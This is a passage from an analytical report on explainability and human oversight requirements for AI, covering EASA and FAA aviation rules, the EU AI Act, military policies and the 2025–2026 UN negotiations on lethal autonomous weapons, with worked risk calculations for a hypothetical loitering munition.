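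EASA also proposes two restrictions that do not depend on pilots reading explanations. It would at first limit how critical a function AI may perform, and it would prohibit certified systems from learning in service. Developers would train a new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled change. A pilot's experience of the system would then stay valid until the next update, so the system would be more predictable, though no more transparent.

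The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority", and that black boxes whose workings nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It also worries that a system operating outside its intended conditions may generate a made-up solution without alerting the user. EASA's monitoring requirements address part of this problem, but a system that gives a wrong answer with high confidence on a familiar kind of input would pass all the checks.

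Pilots have an interest in keeping decisions with pilots, but the association could still be right. ACAS X is a harder problem for its position. The system relies on a table that people cannot read, so the association's demand, read strictly, might rule it out even though European regulators already allow it.

Aviation professionals seem cautious about AI but not hostile to it. In a survey published by EASA (2025), their average acceptance of AI across eight hypothetical scenarios was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one scenario. Many worried that people would lose skills as AI took over their tasks. Explanations do little to prevent that loss, because reading why a machine chose an airport gives no practice in choosing one.

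The rules are not yet final. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA had launched a two-stage process, with a second proposal due in 2026 that is meant to adapt the general standards to particular fields, such as airworthiness, flight operations and air traffic management. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan reported that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the phase that includes this rulemaking running until 2027.

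### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

EASA presents the proposal as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on measuring explainability, summarises Article 13 of the Act as requiring enough transparency for "deployers" to interpret a system's outputs, and Article 14 as requiring human oversight, including the ability to override.

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the organisation or person that uses a system (the "deployer", such as an airline) must receive instructions covering its capabilities, limitations and accuracy. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system while it runs must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act thus treats knowledge of the system and the authority to override it as separate needs. EASA's operational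 explanations mainly serve the overseers described in Article 14, while the Article 13 instructions resemble a flight manual.

Neither article applies directly to an aircraft. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Act treats cars, railways and marine equipment in much the same way, through their own approval laws. A duty to take the requirements into account is weaker than a duty to apply them, and it leaves each sector some freedom to decide what oversight means.

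Sector rules can also be stricter than the Act. Lefebvre-Renard, Lebe and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the rail industry's strict standards restrict AI to uses where safety does not depend on it. They regard explainability as one of three things needed to change this, along with robustness and a clear definition of the conditions in which a system may operate.

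The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An air-defence battery such as Patriot therefore falls outside Articles 13 and 14, although its crew needs to be able to understand and override the system at least as much as a pilot does.

The Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the rules would start only after the Commission had confirmed that tools for complying with them were available. The final deadlines would be 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU governments and the European Parliament later reached a provisional agreement that included delays, according to CoinGeek's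 *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*. These dates matter less for aircraft, because pilots and airlines will notice a change only when EASA's own rules take effect.

### The American emphasis on assurance

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) focuses instead on how to show that a system is safe. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It recommends introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low, and building on existing certification methods and industry standards. As a strategy document, it has no equivalent to EASA's list of explanations for end users.

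The FAA and EASA differ less than their language suggests. The FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, whereas EASA writes of human-AI teams and virtual co-pilots. But EASA avoids the term "situation awareness" for machines so as not to personify them, and it makes assurance a precondition for explanation. Both agencies want a safety case before a system flies. The practical difference is that a European applicant would also have to show that the system's explanations suit the pilot, which takes time and money and, on present evidence, brings an uncertain benefit.

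Manufacturers sell the same aircraft in Europe and the United States, so they would prefer one set of requirements. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

### When no one supervises in real time

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, which covers operations where the human end user is somewhere else or not involved.

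At Level 3A, a person can override the machine but does not watch it constantly, so she usually depends on alerts to notice problems. If she manages ten drones, each raising about one alert an hour, and each alert takes her three minutes to resolve, she is busy for 30 minutes of every hour. If alerts come at random, about half of them arrive while she is dealing with another. An explanation that takes an extra minute to read raises that share to two-thirds, while one that saves her a minute of working out what happened lowers it to a third. A regulator could therefore test explanations at this level by measuring how long people take to resolve alerts, and could limit the number of drones per person accordingly.

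EASA asks for no operational explanations at Level 3B because there is no end user, but it still expects explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators at every level. The need for operational explanation grows with the machine's authority, then disappears at Level 3B, where that authority is greatest. Safety during a Level 3B flight depends on people having tested the system, limited where it may fly and given it a safe response to failures. After the flight, they can study the recordings, correct the software or ground the fleet.

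Article 14 of the AI Act fits this arrangement awkwardly because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. But the form of oversight can vary with the system's autonomy and risk, and aviation rules need only take the article into account. EASA might therefore argue that monitoring a whole fleet is enough. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that merely putting a human in the loop "is not enough". It also suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but doesn't propose an answer.

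## Military rules on understanding and controlling weapons

The EU AI Act does not cover weapons, so any duty to understand them has to come from armed forces' own policies or from the law of war. American, NATO and British policies all call for understanding of some kind, but they let officials decide how much is enough. States at the United Nations have spent three years drafting common rules for autonomous weapons. Their draft of July 2026 required such weapons to be "explainable", but the chair of the talks removed the word the day before states adopted the text.

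### What American, NATO and British policies require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs how American forces develop and use weapons that can select and engage targets. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026), citing the January 2023 version, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

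The directive requires training and doctrine to teach operators and commanders, before use, what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. During use, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon should also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it should stop or prompt for instructions.

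Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend occupied sites against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, an exemption that seems to cover Patriot.

American operators therefore have no right to an explanation for each choice of target. The closest provision is the "traceable" principle, one of the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 and the directive applies to weapons. It calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how engineers developed it, with data sources and methods that others can audit.

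In 2021, NATO's defence ministers endorsed a principle called "Explainability and Traceability" as part of the alliance's AI strategy. Under this principle, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review procedures at NATO or in member countries. The principle does not specify who must be able to understand the applications.

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), puts into practice principles that the Ministry of Defence published in 2022. One principle is that "relevant individuals" must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must make this understanding possible. How much people need to know depends on their role; an operator, for example, may need to know where a system should not be used and how it fails. The ministry accepts that people cannot fully explain some learning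 systems, but it wants to be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people responsible for the system.

| Policy | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators and commanders | The interface, the system's status and the limits of its autonomy | Binds the department, which can change it |
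| NATO principle | Not specified | AI applications in general | Political commitment by the allies |
| UK JSP 936 | Relevant individuals, according to their role | The system and its outputs | Mandatory within the ministry, but not a law |

All three policies rely on the word "appropriate". This is reasonable up to a point, since a gunner and a software engineer need to know different things, but without a measure of what is appropriate, it is hard for any system to fail the standard. Armed forces could make it stricter by asking trained operators to predict what a weapon will do in unfamiliar situations, much as DARPA's evaluators did, and setting a pass mark.

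### The UN draft of December 2025

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of an instrument on LAWS, without deciding whether it would be binding.

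The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and wrote successive drafts. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from his text. A year later the number had risen above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), spreads understanding and control across the life of a weapon:

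| Stage | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Legal reviews, testing with realistic simulations, training in the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and steps against automation bias |
| Planning an attack | Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements |
| During use | Understandable interfaces, timely deactivation or self-destruction, and no significant change to the mission without human intervention |
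| After an incident | Investigation, reporting and a chain of command that can be held to account |

Most of these provisions set out what states "should" do. A stricter one prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. IHL governs how parties to a conflict fight, and it obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

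The draft did not require a weapon to give reasons for its decisions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at a consultation in January 2026 objected that the draft had also lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in its statement *Box IV* (2026) that the section on testing and training should become part of a binding instrument.

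A separate rule on predictability may still be needed alongside the ban on unforeseeable effects, because a commander can foresee that a weapon will destroy at most one vehicle inside a certain area without being able to predict which one.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

By July, a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability had restored the missing concepts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed it in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC treated this paragraph and the ban on unforeseeable effects as two ways of applying the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

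Pakistan gave the clearest case for keeping all four, according to a transcript of the final week, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its argument runs as follows:

1. People have to decide before an attack whether its anticipated effects would be lawful.
2. They can anticipate the effects only if the system's behaviour is predictable.
3. Their forecast is useful only if the system behaves that way consistently, which makes it reliable.
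4. After an attack, investigators can hold someone accountable only if they can trace what the system did and explain it.

According to this argument, the commander needs the first two properties and the investigator needs the other two. Before Pakistan spoke, Russia had told the same meeting that it did not understand what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them, though it was willing to work on definitions.

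The revised draft that the chair circulated on 3 September kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Another United Nations transcript records the reaction that afternoon. Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the removal of "explainable". The United States wanted to delete the whole subparagraph, though it was prepared to work with the concepts. Israel supported deletion because it found the standards unclear, especially "traceable". Pakistan, Ireland, Switzerland and others defended the remaining wording. Switzerland asked how an attacker could assess the likely harm to civilians without being able to predict a weapon's effects.

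Turkey wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable", because nobody can guarantee how a complex system, whether a machine or a human operator, will behave. Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability was impossible. Their positions were therefore fairly close, and a numerical standard might have reconciled them. For example, a state could require a weapon to stay within its predicted error rate in 95 per cent of realistic trials.

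A representative of Nottingham University offered definitions that would have addressed part of Russia's complaint. Traceability would mean recording and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, while explainability would mean understanding them under foreseeable conditions of use. In an investigation, a log may show that a weapon classified a bus as a missile launcher at 14:02 without showing what about the bus led to the error.

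The United States and Turkey both belong to NATO, whose own principle contains the words "explainability" and "traceability". Their attitude to these words was different at the UN, probably because other states might one day use a treaty to challenge the legality of their weapons, whereas each NATO member interprets the alliance's principle for itself. Turkey also stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

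### Who has to exercise control, and over what

Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. The listed measures included a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation and a way to deactivate the weapon. "Context-appropriate" meant that the form of control could vary. For instance, a weapon defending a ship on the open sea may need less supervision than one searching a town.

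By September the chair had changed the phrase to "control and human judgment" and dealt with context in a separate paragraph on factors to consider. According to a third United Nations transcript, Israel had objected that the original phrase might imply continuous human control while the weapon operates. It argued that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. The Nottingham representative noted that "human" no longer applied to "control" in the new wording. Greece supported the change because the text made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

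Ireland had proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore doubted that this was feasible, giving the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to think and intervene. In such cases people cannot supervise the system live, so they have to control it through the decision to switch it on and the limits they set beforehand.

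The ICRC's position was closer to Singapore's than one might expect. It told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack. They can do this by ruling out the systems that are hardest to control and restricting the rest. Control over effects seems the more useful test, because an operator with a live video feed and a stop button may still have little influence over what happens, whereas a commander can greatly limit a weapon's effects by confining it to an empty stretch of sea.

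The ICRC insisted that these restrictions could not be optional, but the last drafts loosened some of them. Sri Lanka objected to the words "as feasible" in the paragraph on factors to consider. It feared that in intense fighting, a state could call human monitoring unfeasible and then treat an unmonitored attack as lawful.

### What states adopted on 4 September

The group worked late into the last night and officially stopped the clock, so its report is dated Friday 4 September, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), includes the new definition. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch summarised the rest for a preparatory committee the following week.

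| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 wording | Status of the September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" | Adopted |
| What it can do | Identify, select and engage a target | The same, "in a way that results in loss of life" | Adopted |
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement | Adopted, according to the chair |
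| Understanding | People understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects | People can understand its use and anticipated effects | Adopted, according to the chair |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable | Absent | Present | Draft of 3 September |
| Explainable | Absent | Absent, after appearing in July | Draft of 3 September |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | Provision deleted | Draft of 3 September |

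The general duty to make autonomous weapons understandable remained after the last day of negotiations. The chair's summary does not mention predictability, reliability or traceability, so it is unclear whether those words also remained.

The wording in the first row of the table could make that duty harder to fulfil. Sari explains that "functionally integrated" suggested parts that a weapon needs to work, such as a launcher. "Operating together" may also cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target today and another finds one tomorrow. People may then not be able to say in advance which combination is the weapon. If a network has five sensors, three programs that analyse their data and four launchers, one of each can combine in 60 ways. Testers who want operators to understand "the system" would have to test all 60 or show that the differences do not matter.

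In den Bosch put some understandings on record before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. It covers a system if people give it a category of targets and the system determines which objects to attack. It does not cover a system given a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles.

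Supporters of a treaty were lukewarm about the result. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations but said it did not fully reflect the group's progress. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

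The elements were only recommendations, so the next step was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

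A clear majority backed that proposal early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it then shrank. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but his account of the successive wordings is specific:

1. Negotiate a legally binding protocol.
2. Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
3. Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol.
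4. Drop the presumption.
5. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed on the sixth version on 21 November. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument. Jurist reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

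| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is sufficient, and states should choose their own forms of human control |
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Turkey | Accepts the September elements as a technical reference, but not as a step towards a binding treaty |
| Majority | A binding protocol, which 98 states supported or were open to negotiating by Stop Killer Robots' count |
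| ICRC | Binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because states have a timetable and a detailed text to start from, but any one of them can still prevent the result from becoming law.

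### Does a commander need reasons?

In 2021 the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It reasoned that the law of war places obligations on people, so a commander has to judge whether an attack will respect the law. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, place or moment of the attack. She can make that judgement only if she knows roughly what the weapon will do in the conditions it will meet.

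This argument strongly supports predictability but supports explainability less well, because a commander might predict a weapon's effects from thorough tests without knowing how its software works. Pilots rely on ACAS X in much the same way.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes a system's predictability from its understandability, which is how well people can tell why it does what it does. A system that performs consistently in tests may still surprise its users when the surroundings change or an enemy tries to fool it. Knowing why it succeeds or fails helps people judge whether the test results will hold in new conditions. According to the study, how much understanding people need depends on the mission and their role.

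In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood disputes the value of explainability for users. He argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that most of the others use simple kinds that are easy to explain. For opaque systems, explanations mainly help the designers and troubleshooters who can change the software. People who deploy a weapon gain more from learning to work with it through practice. Wood also warns that users may think an explainable weapon is safer than it is and check it less. He objects to inflated hopes for explainable AI in armed forces, but not to its use.

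His claim that most military AI is simple may already be out of date, because small attack drones increasingly use neural networks to recognise targets. His warning about false reassurance has better support. In the Western Australian experiments, students who saw more of a machine's reasoning agreed with it more often but did not reliably catch more of its mistakes. Those students could check each recommendation against a map, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon may have no chance to check its choice of target.

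### A loitering munition over a limited area

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army uses one to attack an enemy radar mounted on a lorry. The munition recognises such vehicles with a neural network, and enemy jamming cuts its radio link soon after launch. The commander has specified a category of target rather than a particular vehicle she has identified, so the munition falls within the definition that states adopted in September.

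In tests, the network mistook an ordinary lorry for the radar once in 500 times. The commander first considers a search of 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes. She expects 20 civilian lorries to be there at the start and a main road to bring in 30 more. If the errors are independent and the munition does not find the radar first, the chance that it picks out at least one civilian lorry is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

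She then limits the search to 4 square kilometres away from the road and to 10 minutes, in which she expects the munition to meet only four civilian lorries. The chance falls to 1 − 0.998⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. This cuts the risk by more than nine-tenths, although she has learned nothing about how the network works. The result supports the ICRC, the UN drafts and the American directive, which all emphasise limits on area and time. It also supports Wood, because an explanation of the final choice could not reach her through the jamming, and she could not act on it if it did.

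The calculation depends, however, on the figure of one in 500. Suppose the engineers examine the network's few mistakes and find that it relies heavily on a tall, folding structure on the back of the vehicle. They test it on lorries with folded cranes, which were rare in the original trials, and it mistakes one in five of them for the radar. If one of the four lorries in the area carries a crane, the chance of a mistaken attack rises to

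1 − 0.8 × 0.998³ ≈ 20 per cent.

Only an explanation revealed that the weapon was less predictable than its average error rate suggested. The engineers needed that explanation first, as Wood would expect. But the commander needs the result in a form she can use when planning, such as "do not use near building sites or ports". If the warning does not reach her, she will base a careful legal judgement on the wrong error rate. Patriot's testers knew of a similar weakness that its crews had not learned to recognise.

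Wood seems right that the commander has little use for reasons for each decision, and the ICRC and UNIDIR seem right that somebody has to understand why the weapon makes mistakes. The December draft covered this case fairly well through its provisions on testing, limitations and training, but it did not require engineers to find out why a weapon failed a test. Requiring explainability from developers could have filled that gap. Area limits also work less well when the network is used to detect people, because it may not reliably distinguish a soldier trying to surrender from one who is fighting, however small the area.

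If the munition hits a civilian lorry, investigators will want to know what its sensors detected. The munition destroys its memory on impact, and in this example the jamming also prevents it from transmitting a record before it dives. Investigators could run the same software on pictures of similar lorries, but only if the army had kept an exact copy of the version in the munition.
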